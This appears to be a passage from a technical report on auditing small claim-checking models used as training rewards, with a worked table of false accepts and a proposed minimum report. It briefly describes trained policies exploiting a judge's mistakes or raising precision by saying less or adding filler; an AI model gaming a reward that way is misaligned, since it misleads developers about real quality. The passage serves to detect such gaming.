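A low error rate among accepted claims can hide a high rate of false accepts, so the audit should include rejected claims too. Suppose the student accepts 9,000 of 10,000 claims, and the teacher checks 300 accepted and 300 rejected ones. It disagrees with 6 of the acceptances and 90 of the rejections. Scaled up to all the claims, this gives:

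| Student's verdict | Teacher: supported | Teacher: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 8,820 | 180 |
| Unsupported | 300 | 700 |

By the teacher's standard, only 2% of the claims the student accepted were unsupported, but the student accepted 180 of the 880 unsupported claims (20%). It also wrongly rejected about 3% of the supported claims.

### Checks that don't depend on the teacher

These figures measure only agreement with the teacher. Suppose 5% of the accepted claims assert a cause when the evidence shows only a sequence of events, and the teacher accepts such claims too. An audit of 300 accepted claims would include about 15 of them, and the teacher would accept them all, as it would in a larger audit.

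People can find these errors if they read the evidence carefully. A sample of 100 accepted claims would contain at least one of them more than 99% of the time. With the documents supplied, checking 300 claims would take a little over eight hours at the pace of MiniCheck's developers. But people who see only the teacher's search results can't tell when the search has failed, so they should search for themselves or use a source the teacher didn't, such as a specialist database. The recheck of VeriScore's biographical claims against Wikipedia showed how much a different source can change the result.

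A judge from another model family, with its own search, can check many more outputs than people can. Developers should keep it for the final evaluation, because using it to choose between versions of the policy will favour those that benefit from the judge's mistakes. Even a judge that helped to select the checker's training data can expose gross failures, as GPT-4o did in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Subtler errors are harder to expose, because models from different families often make the same mistakes, and two searches can lead to the same inaccurate web page.

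### A minimum report

Reviewing earlier research, *EvoRS* (2026) concludes that developers must evaluate a reward on the outputs a policy produces during training as well as on fixed test sets. Anyone who uses a small checker as a reward should publish at least the following:

- The share of unsupported claims the checker accepts and the share of supported claims it rejects, both measured on the trained policy's outputs. People should label part of the sample, and the same figures for the starting model would show whether training had made the checker less reliable.
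- The student's agreement with its teacher at regular steps during training, separately for accepted and rejected claims. In the table above, overall agreement is 95%. If the number of false accepts doubled at the expense of correct acceptances, it would still be 93%.
- The starting and trained policies' results under an independent judge, including relevance, completeness and the number of claims per answer. These would show whether precision had improved only because the policy said less or added filler.

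The teacher checks would add little work to training. Checking 600 claims at each of ten points during a run takes 6,000 verdicts in total. A single training step in a run like Li and colleagues', with 512 answers per step, needs about 10,000 verdicts if each answer contains 20 claims.
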